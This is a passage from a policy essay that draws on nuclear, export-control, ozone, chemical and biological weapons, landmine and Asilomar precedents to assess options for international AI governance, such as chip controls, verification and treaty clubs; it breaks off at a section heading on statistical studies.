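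North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Membership had not stopped it, and its government thought the bomb was worth the consequences of leaving. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil in return for security assurances that Russia, the United States and Britain gave in 1994, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. Any government asked to give up a dangerous AI programme in exchange for promises will know what happened to Ukraine.

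### What carries over to AI

The comparison with nuclear weapons fits AI chips best. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to control chips like enriched uranium, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that both are expensive to produce and easy to count.

The nuclear analogy is weakest for the models trained on those chips, since a thief can copy a model but not plutonium. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues find no nuclear parallel for releasing a trained model and add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Real bombs also still need about as much uranium as they used to, unlike the bombs in Toner's comparison.

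Seismometers around the world can detect a nuclear test, whereas a developer can keep a new AI model secret. AI is also, in the words of Rendall and colleagues, "a technology that escapes easy counting", and two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead. Hiroshima settled the question of whether nuclear weapons were dangerous before negotiations began, and AI has had no comparable event.

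AI has more than a billion users, while nuclear power has a few hundred civilian operators, and private companies lead AI development. This makes any restriction on AI more costly and unpopular. Emery-Xu and colleagues see one advantage in private development, because companies have to obey national laws, whereas states often break their treaties.

Hatz replies that the analogy is useful even where it fails. Finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is informative, and Oppenheimer's plan for an international authority makes similarly radical ideas easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but it does not support copying the treaty because it worked for nuclear weapons.

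Emery-Xu and colleagues do want to copy part of it. They classify ways of governing a technology by who enforces the rules (professional bodies and companies, national governments, or international bodies) and by the stage at which they act, which may be development, spread or use. They expect professional norms and national standards to help with AI but to give way when profit or national security is at stake. That leaves four possibilities for military AI:

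- A small club of great powers keeps the technology from spreading, agrees norms for using it, and compensates everyone else. They call this "NPT+".
- All states, including the great powers, accept verified limits on development.
- One international body controls the most advanced AI, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed for atomic energy.
- One state or company gets so far ahead that it can dictate terms.

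They judge the first the most feasible because it has a strong precedent and leaves the great powers' position alone. By contrast, they find no clear case of great powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They don't count the ban on biological weapons, because the powers that signed it had nuclear weapons and thought such weapons added little. The United States left its 1972 missile defence treaty with the Soviet Union once missile defences began to look workable.

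If they are right, the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would be the first of its kind. But the claim is somewhat hard to test, because almost any successful limit can be explained afterwards by saying that the weapon was not very useful. Governments may have come to see a weapon that way partly because they had agreed to do without it.

A larger weakness of NPT+, which the proposal acknowledges, is that it does little about competition among its members. Nuclear competition eventually slowed because a country that could retaliate after any attack gained little from another thousand warheads. Nobody knows whether the advantage from better AI will level off in the same way. If each improvement keeps bringing an advantage, members will keep cutting corners to get it, and a treaty that kept out everyone except the United States and China would do nothing to slow the race between them,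 which is the most dangerous one. NPT+ also requires that other countries can benefit from AI without holding the technology or its riskiest inputs. That may be possible if they can use models remotely, but not if ordinary economic life comes to depend on the same chips that train dangerous systems.

For these reasons, Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend investing in verification now, including the chip tracking that Barnett also favours, and leaving governments to choose later between a club, a set of limits and an international monopoly. All three would need verification. Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, is fairly hopeful. He argues that if inspectors concentrate on chips and engineers develop the methods in time, verifying an AI treaty could become about as hard as verifying nuclear treaties. However, the nuclear methods took decades to develop, and Iraq still evaded them.

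## Export controls on computers, satellites, encryption and space cooperation

Few people outside governments and power companies buy uranium, so suppliers could restrict it without disturbing ordinary trade. Computers, encryption and satellites are dual-use technologies, with both civilian and military uses, and businesses everywhere want them. In that respect they resemble AI more than nuclear weapons do. The United States has tried for decades to keep such technology from the Soviet Union and then from China, and its own companies and allies bore much of the cost.

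### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, restricted what the West sold to the Soviet Union, its allies and China. It began work in Paris in January 1950 and closed in 1994. The members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, and by 1989 there were seventeen. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) explains that members followed a secret gentlemen's agreement instead of a treaty, partly because some governments might have had to leave if their parliaments had debated it.

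CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. The industrial list caused nearly all the arguments. It banned some goods unless the committee made an exception, limited the quantity of others, and let members sell a third group if they monitored how the buyer used them. The number of banned items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958.

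Every CoCom member had to agree to an exception, so each had a veto. In 1977 the committee considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. But American exporters accounted for about two-fifths of the requests, and CoCom approval added an average of 40 days to a US export case.

The veto covered only the sales that governments reported. A CIA assessment described this reliance on self-reporting as perhaps CoCom's greatest weakness, because a dishonest exporter could choose not to apply. One French official told the Office of Technology Assessment, "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter." However, companies did some of the committee's policing for it by watching their foreign competitors for illegal sales.

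American aid helped bring CoCom's members together. In 1949 the US gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with the East was worth about $1.8 billion. A US law threatened to end aid to countries that sold banned goods, although Washington never carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, so aid can't explain why CoCom lasted another 39 years.

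Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* examines how the allies built this cooperation. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), CoCom worked best in the 1960s, when members agreed on a short list of goods with clear military value, and weakened when the United States stopped showing restraint. During the détente of the 1970s, the United States sought many exceptions for its own firms, and its partners did the same. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for exports to the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies. It also pressed them to restrict personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. It used export controls to punish Soviet conduct too, a purpose its partners had never agreed to.

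### The Toshiba-Kongsberg breach

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union four machines for cutting ship propellers, for $17.4 million according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Each machine was two storeys high and could move its cutting tools along nine axes at once, which made propellers smoother and therefore quieter. CoCom banned machines with three or more axes, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that these had two. Kongsberg, a company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls under a similar false description. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviet Union four smaller machines for $10.7 million. It had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but Lind and Mastanduno write that it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

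The United States had trouble getting its allies to investigate. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's personal account, recalls that Washington approached Tokyo twice in 1986. The Japanese government relied on information from Toshiba to reject the second approach, and admitted the breach only in mid-1987, after American press reports. Norwegian police then found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices between 1974 and 1984, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*.

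Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and in 1988 Congress imposed trade sanctions on the companies involved. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be very informative, and some of the people making estimates had an agenda. The CIA officer recalls that many in the Defense Department used the case to argue for more spending on submarines.

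### How much time CoCom bought

The Soviet Union responded to exclusion mainly by stealing technology. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were collecting foreign technology. A CIA official said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied some 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated, using documents from a Soviet informant, that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and had shrunk to 4 to 6 years a decade later. The two estimates differ for the 1970s, though they may measure different things, and neither separates the effect of the controls from other causes of the West's lead.

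Lind and Mastanduno think the most important factor was probably the Soviet economy. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods. Some made British suppliers of chemical equipment rewrite "open valve A" as "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, its technology was out of date. If this is right, CoCom is a poor guide to how exclusion works against a country that learns quickly. Lind and Mastanduno argue that China, the target of today's chip controls, is such a country.

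### Wassenaar, a club without a veto

CoCom's members couldn't agree on whom to restrict after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1996 they and others, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement. It now has 42 participants, who agree on a common list of sensitive goods and tell one another about some of their sales.

Each government in the Wassenaar Arrangement makes its own licensing decisions. A participant can even sell a product to a buyer whom another participant has just refused, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The arrangement names no target country, and China isn't a member. Russia has used its membership to obstruct updates to the control list and to gather intelligence, which is the danger that critics of inclusion warn of. When the United States wanted to restrict technology for China, it negotiated separately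 with the few countries whose cooperation it needed.

### Supercomputers and the moving threshold

Supercomputers should have been easy to control, because in the 1980s nearly all of them came from the United States and Japan. The two countries agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales. Governments measured the machines' speed in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and required a licence to export any machine above a set limit. The table shows how the US limit changed. From 1996 the limit applied to a group of countries that included Russia, China and India.

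| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit doubled about every 14 months between February 1994 and January 2002, as ordinary computers were catching up with it. A 1999 desktop computer ran at about 1,300 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association, more than six times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1992. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

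A buyer could also link many unrestricted computers into a cluster. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that clusters built from ordinary parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the legal limit for a single machine was 28,000. The report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India.

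But the government raised the limit faster than the evidence justified. Officials defended the 2002 increase by saying that ten companies would soon be selling machines of about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO asked the ten companies and found that only one was making such a machine (*Export Controls*, 2002). The officials had relied on information from the computer industry, which wanted to sell to China. GAO had also reported in 1998 that foreign manufacturers offered little competition and that US firms knew of no sales lost to them in the restricted countries. Clusters were also harder to operate than single machines. A fixed limit would eventually have failed as technology improved, but lobbying probably made it fail sooner.

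Checks on buyers worked badly. Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for its nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov, and the United States had to negotiate for two years to get them moved to a commercial centre in the same town. In January 2002 a US official said that inspectors still had about 700 checks on exported computers to do.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government classed most encryption software as a munition. American companies could sell strong versions at home and in Canada but usually only weak ones in the rest of the world, so that intelligence agencies could still read foreign messages.

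The usual export version had a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values. The 128-bit version that Americans could use allows about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using spare time on his colleagues' computers.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free strong encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The export rules didn't cover printed books. The State Department had allowed the export of a textbook that contained encryption code but refused a licence for a disk with the same code. Zimmermann's supporters therefore published PGP's code on paper, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned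 thousands of pages of a later version and turned them back into working software.

Foreign companies sold encryption that US controls kept American companies from exporting. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In 1998 the United States persuaded the other Wassenaar participants to add stronger mass-market encryption to their common control list, but each government could still decide which exports to license. In January 2000 the United States let its companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review.

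The controls probably delayed the routine use of strong encryption by several years, which is what the intelligence agencies wanted. Some companies shipped weak encryption to everyone, Americans included, because they didn't want to maintain two versions. This still put the public at risk long afterwards. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on the old export-grade keys, which programmers had never removed.

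### Communications satellites

In the 1990s American companies often launched satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After some of the rockets failed, Congress heard allegations that two manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, had passed technical advice to China while investigating the accidents. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites to the US Munitions List in March 1999, which put them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). China could no longer buy or launch satellites with American parts, and even sales to close allies required an arms licence.

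The French manufacturer Alcatel Space began offering satellites that it said contained no parts subject to ITAR. A Chinese rocket launched the first, Apstar 6, in 2005, and several more followed. China also built satellites and sold them to Nigeria and Venezuela. But the French satellites still depended on American suppliers. In 2013 Aeroflex, a US electronics maker, paid a penalty for exporting controlled parts without licences. Some of those parts had gone into the French satellites, and the French company stopped offering the line.

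American satellite manufacturers lost market share after the rules changed in 1999, though estimates of how much vary. According to industry figures, their share of worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue fell from about 63 percent before the change to about 42 percent in the years after it. The Economist reported in 2008 that their share of commercial satellite production had dropped from 83 to 50 percent. In a 2007 survey by the US Air Force and the Commerce Department, companies attributed about $588 million a year in lost foreign sales to the rules.

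Observers disagree about how much of this the controls caused. The market for communications satellites collapsed at about the same time, along with the telecommunications boom. European manufacturers had been merging and improving, with help from their governments. Customers also ordered only about twenty large satellites a year, so a few contracts could move the figures by many percentage points. The survey relied on companies' own explanations for their lost sales, and they had a reason to blame the rule because they wanted it repealed. But buyers did complain about delays, and a French company probably would not have designed a satellite to avoid the rules if customers hadn't cared about them.

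In 2014 the United States returned most commercial satellites to the ordinary export list but kept the ban on sales to China. Most Western satellites contain American parts, so the ban has kept Chinese rockets out of much of the commercial launch market since 1999, a larger effect than its critics usually acknowledge.

### China and the space station

Fifteen countries, including Russia but not China, signed the agreement for the International Space Station in 1998. Chinese officials said in 2007 that they would like to take part, but the United States did not agree. In April 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, written by Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman who objected to China's human rights record and feared that the country would steal technology. The amendment bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese companies without specific permission, and Congress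 has renewed it every year since.

China launched a small orbiting laboratory in September 2011 and the core of a full station, Tiangong, in 2021. Crews have lived on the station continuously since June 2022. China has invited experiments from other countries, and in 2025 it agreed to train Pakistani astronauts.

In 1992, nineteen years before the Wolf Amendment, China's government approved a crewed space programme with a space station as its final stage. That timing complicates the common claim that the station, Tiangong, proves exclusion backfires. Exclusion may have made the station a higher priority and encouraged China to make every part itself. Nobody can say whether China, if included, would have settled for a place on the International Space Station, as Europe and Japan did.

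Limits on cooperation with China also hindered American scientists. In 2013 NASA turned Chinese researchers away from a conference on distant planets, and several astronomers threatened a boycott. Wolf said his amendment did not require the exclusion, and NASA reversed its decision. In 2023 NASA had to certify its plans to Congress before researchers it funded could apply to study Moon rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back.

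### Where exclusion lasted

| Technology | Who could supply it | Could the excluded side replace it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced goods for the Soviet bloc | CoCom members and a few neutral countries | Only slowly, by theft and copying | Controls lasted 44 years, with leaks |
| Supercomputers | Two countries, then anyone with ordinary computers | Yes, with clusters | The US limit rose almost a thousandfold |
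| Encryption | Programmers in dozens of countries | Yes, by copying the software | Washington dropped most controls in 2000 |
| Satellites | Mainly the United States and Europe | Partly | The ban on China continues; rules for allies eased |
| A space station | The existing partners | Yes, over decades and at great expense | The exclusion continues, but China has its own |

Exclusion lasted longest where suppliers were few and mostly stayed united. It failed fastest for encryption, because a single copy abroad was enough to defeat the control. Unity among suppliers was not enough in the case of the space station, because the partners kept China out but China could afford a substitute. How long a control lasts also does not show how much it achieves, since the ban on bilateral work with NASA has been easy to maintain but did not stop China from putting people in orbit.

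For AI, this suggests that controls on chips should last longer than controls on published models. The supercomputer limits also show that a fixed speed limit soon covers ordinary products, and that their sellers will press to raise it before it does.

These cases are well known, however, and a different selection would give a different impression. Including China's decades-long effort to build advanced military jet engines would make exclusion look more effective. Including armed drones would make it look less effective, because several Middle Eastern governments bought Chinese ones after the United States refused to sell them its own. The same country also led the exclusion in every case here, so the cases can't show whether another leader would have done better. The records are uneven too, because companies that lose a sale complain to Congress and commission a study, whereas a weapon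 that a rival built five years late leaves little public trace.

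## Treaties open to all, and agreements made without the great powers

China built its own space station after the United States kept it out of the international one, but it joined the worldwide treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It accepted money from richer countries to convert its factories, and by 2007 it had closed nearly all its plants for making the most damaging of these chemicals. The treaty admits any state that accepts its obligations. Other agreements began with whichever states or scientists were willing, and some went ahead without the most powerful governments.

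### Why joining the Montreal Protocol paid

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers once used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998.

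The countries that made and used most of the chemicals did most of the negotiating. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how the members then brought in nearly everyone else by penalizing countries that stayed out and helping those that joined.

The penalty was a ban on trade. Members stopped importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports of six kinds of goods containing the chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered banning goods made with CFCs that no longer contained any, such as circuit boards, but a panel of experts advised against this in 1993 because inspectors could find the traces only at great expense or not at all. Under *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment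 Programme, members could exempt an outsider that obeyed the limits and supplied data to prove it. The penalty therefore fell on states that refused the limits, whether or not they had signed.

A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year got ten extra years to meet each target. In 1990 the members also created a fund to pay these countries' added cost of switching to other chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million for India and China, which had made adequate funding a condition of joining. By June 2026 it had allocated $4.5 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Rich and poor countries each hold seven seats on the committee that approves projects, and a vote passes only with two-thirds of each group.

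The threat of a ban on imports of goods made with CFCs probably helped to bring South Korea into the treaty, though members never imposed the ban. South Korean factories made 36 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the country used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, so it could probably have supplied itself. It also expected the switch to other chemicals to cost far more than the fund would pay. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, much of it to the United States and Europe, and the ban might have closed those markets. South Korea joined in 1992, and experts rejected the ban the following year.

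Each country that joined made staying out more expensive, because the remaining outsiders could trade only with one another. From 1993, a member also had to count its exports to outsiders as its own consumption, which gave exporters a reason to press their customers to join. Nordhaus recommends this kind of club for the climate, though he is wary of payments between members. The ozone fund avoided much of the bargaining he fears by paying agreed costs and using the UN's existing scale to set contributions.

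Nobody can say how much of the result came from the trade ban. Duncan Brack, who wrote a book on the subject, found that even the negotiators disagreed about its purpose. Some mainly wanted to attract members, and others mainly wanted to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. The ban seems to have mattered most to South Korea, while the money seems to have mattered most to India and China.

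### Industry changes its mind, and the ozone layer recovers

American manufacturers had insisted they had no affordable alternative to CFCs, but in October 1986 DuPont, the largest US producer, announced that substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years, given the right incentives. The substitutes would cost more, so they would sell only if governments restricted CFCs, and worldwide limits would stop foreign competitors from undercutting the new products. DuPont could afford to lose CFCs, which brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it hoped to sell the substitutes.

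The cost then turned out lower than expected. Many firms found they needed no substitute chemical. Texas Instruments redesigned its circuit board production to need less cleaning and saved more than $300,000 a year.

The United States had another reason to act, which is missing from most models of an AI race. In the late 1980s its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would prevent enough skin cancers to justify the cost to Americans, even if no other country did the same. The United States could therefore begin without having to trust other countries to follow.

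Members also tightened the limits quickly. Rich countries had first promised to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, but they ended nearly all of it by 1996. According to the OECD, consumption of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, fell by 88 percent in the European Union and 85 percent in Japan between 1986 and 1994. Over the same years it rose by 95 percent in China and 193 percent in India, which were using their extra time. Every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol by 2009, and members have now phased out nearly 99 percent of the substances it controls.

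The ozone layer responds slowly because the old ozone-depleting chemicals remain in the air for decades. The World Meteorological Organization (2026) reports that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the layer there was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. Scientists expect a full recovery over Antarctica in about 2066.

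At least one large violation occurred. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising for several years, although governments were reporting almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government raided factories, and emissions soon fell. Researchers could detect the violation without entering China because they could sample the air elsewhere.

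Wide membership achieves little by itself. China and India joined the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, but it did not require them to cut their emissions. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and demand substantial cuts, all at once. Canada's emissions were 30 percent above its Kyoto target in 2005, and it faced no serious penalty. Barrett adds that when the United States stayed out, Canada and Japan demanded and got easier terms for joining.

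### Biological and chemical weapons

Two weapons treaties offer a closer comparison, because each bans a whole class of weapon and nearly every state belongs to both. They differ mainly in their provisions for inspection.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members in 2025 | Nearly 190 | 193 |
| Inspection | None | Regular visits to declared sites, and visits to any site at short notice |
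| Penalty for staying out | None | Members may not sell outsiders the most dangerous chemicals |
| Permanent staff | A handful | About 500 |
| Declared stocks destroyed | Nobody checks | All 72,000 tonnes, by July 2023 |

A state that joins the Biological Weapons Convention promises never to develop, make or keep such weapons. If it suspects another member of breaking that promise, it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

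The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and broke it almost at once. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research, as part of a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Former Soviet scientists have said that their superiors assumed the United States was cheating too. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but without inspections it had no good way to prove that.

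Members tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, which ended the talks that Ryan discusses. American officials said that the proposed visits would not catch a determined cheat, but could expose the secrets of drug companies and of the country's biodefence work. The first part of the objection was reasonable, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can make weapons with much the same equipment, and a small vial of culture is enough to start production.

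Chemical companies, unlike drug companies, helped design the inspections they would face by advising the negotiators and opening plants for trial visits. When the US Senate hesitated to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, the treaty's trade penalty on non-members led the industry's main association to lobby for ratification. It warned that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out.

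Under the convention, a member can also demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within twelve hours. Under the AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the council would instead have to approve such an inspection by consensus. But no member has ever used the chemical convention's procedure, perhaps because governments fear making a false accusation or provoking retaliation in kind.

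Syria showed the limits of inspection. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. International teams removed and destroyed the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared. But Syria had kept some back, and UN-backed investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors prepared to search more than 100 suspected sites.

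The chemical convention has clearly done more, but inspection is only part of the reason. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, which were old and of doubtful military use. Chemical weapons also come in tonnes, which makes them easier to find and count than biological ones. Large data centres are similarly easier to find and count than stolen copies of a model.

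### A ban on landmines without the great powers

In the mid-1990s governments discussed landmines in a UN forum where any state could block a decision. In May 1996 they agreed to modest limits that still allowed armies to use mines, although campaigners had wanted a complete ban. Six organisations had founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and by 1996 it was a coalition of hundreds of groups with the support of the Red Cross and several medium-sized states. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a treaty banning landmines completely.

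The rules for the final talks on banning anti-personnel mines, held in Oslo, let two-thirds of the participants outvote the rest. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean border, and did not sign when the others refused. Russia and China stayed out as well. In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty that allows no reservations and obliges members to destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. It has no trade penalty and no regular inspections. A state that stays out risks only its reputation, and campaigners publish a yearly report on who makes and uses mines.

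Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 treaty members have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million anti-personnel mines in total. More than 50 states have made these mines. Only 12 of them have not given up the right to do so, and four appear to be making or developing them now.

Some countries outside the treaty changed their behaviour too. In *Norms without the great powers*, Bower (2015) argues that the ban created a standard that influenced even the United States. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that until 2024 the United States had exported no mines, made no new ones and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also paid more than any other country for clearing them. This is evidence that an agreement can affect a great power that rejects it. But the United States has air power and precision weapons, so it could do without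 mines more easily than most countries.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where it has laid mines on a large scale since 2022, was a harder test for the treaty. Five countries that border Russia have left: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, and Finland and Poland in early 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty doesn't permit. The United States sent Ukraine mines in late 2024, and in December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that lets American commanders use mines anywhere.

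The treaty still has 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell below 4,000 in 2013 but reached 6,929 in 2025. Half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar, which never joined, and Syria, where people were returning to mined land after the war. Armed groups cannot join a treaty between states, and their home-made mines have caused many of the casualties in recent years.

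The ban thus held best where members felt no threat from states outside it. Members left because a powerful neighbour that had not joined was using the weapon they had given up. Public opinion could embarrass the United States but had little effect on Russia.

### Asilomar: who was in the room

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that a harmless laboratory bacterium carrying added genes, such as those from a tumour virus, might escape and spread. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks. No one is known to have broken this moratorium, although it had no legal force.

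In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed rooms and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside. They would put off the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for any institution that received its money. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants, while private companies complied voluntarily. As evidence of safety accumulated, the NIH relaxed most of the rules within a decade. No one has traced an outbreak of disease to this research.

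Nearly all the participants were molecular biologists, most of them American. A few lawyers spoke, and sixteen journalists attended. The organisers invited almost nobody to speak for the technicians who would handle the organisms or for people living near the laboratories. They also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. Soviet scientists took part while their government was secretly expanding Biopreparat.

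Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for considering the consequences of their work but called the process inadequate, because scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the politics of science, argue that the meeting treated a public question as a technical one about laboratory safety that only experts could answer. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of this research at Harvard and MIT for several months. A panel of residents, including a nurse and a businessman, heard the evidence and recommended that the research continue with a few extra safeguards.

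The Cambridge panel is evidence for both sides. Its members were ordinary citizens who understood the subject and reached a moderate decision, so excluding the public had been unnecessary. But they largely endorsed the experts' rules. A broader meeting at Asilomar might have produced similar precautions with more public trust, or its participants might have argued about weapons and human genetics until the moratorium collapsed.

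### What an AI agreement could borrow

In the agreements that worked best, members gave up something they could replace. Refrigerator makers had other gases, most armies had other weapons, and biologists could continue their research more carefully. A government that expects AI to decide wars, or a developer that earns nearly all its revenue from AI, has no substitute for a frontier model. Narrower limits would require members to give up less. For example, a ban on publishing models with a virologist's skills would still let drug companies use those models under supervision.

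Trade penalties would also have a gap. Members of an AI treaty could refuse chips to outsiders and block their models, as Ho and colleagues suggest, but they could rarely tell whether an outsider had used a forbidden model to design an ordinary product, just as customs officers could not tell whether a circuit board had been made with CFCs. Members also could not safely copy the ten-year grace period. Small users of CFCs did little damage in a decade because the harm added up slowly, but ten more years of training dangerous models might be enough for a catastrophe.

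Countries without a frontier developer could use the Ottawa method to ban certain uses of AI at home, or to refuse services from companies that reject inspection, but they could not prevent training in the United States or China. Asilomar depended on a community of researchers whose main funder could punish them. Companies and their investors pay for most frontier AI, so no research agency has comparable power over it. A government could still make its own purchases conditional on safety rules.

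The Montreal Protocol's method of tightening limits would be more useful. Once members agree on a stricter timetable for a chemical already on the list, the timetable binds all of them six months later, with no new ratification. If members cannot agree, the rules allow a vote, so no single state has a veto. An AI treaty could use the same method to lower its training threshold as algorithms improve. In practice, however, ozone negotiators have decided by consensus, and the United States and China would probably insist on consensus for AI.

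## What statistical studies of treaties and sanctions find

The Montreal Protocol had a trade ban and a fund for poorer countries, and it covered chemicals that industry could replace. Because all three were present at once, researchers can't tell from its history which mattered most. They can compare dozens or hundreds of agreements to look for treaties that had only one of these features, and to check whether a famous success was typical.

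It is hard to measure whether treaties change what states do, mainly because states tend to join treaties they already mean to keep. Suppose 80 of 100 countries don't want nuclear weapons and sign a treaty against them, while the other 20 don't sign and 10 of them build a bomb. The treaty would look effective because no member is armed, even though it changed nobody's behaviour. Statisticians call this a selection problem. It affects sanctions too, because governments mostly impose them on countries that have already ignored a warning. Assigning countries to treaties at random would solve the problem, but no government would agree to that, so researchers have to correct for selection using whatever they can measure.

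### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, corrected for who joined

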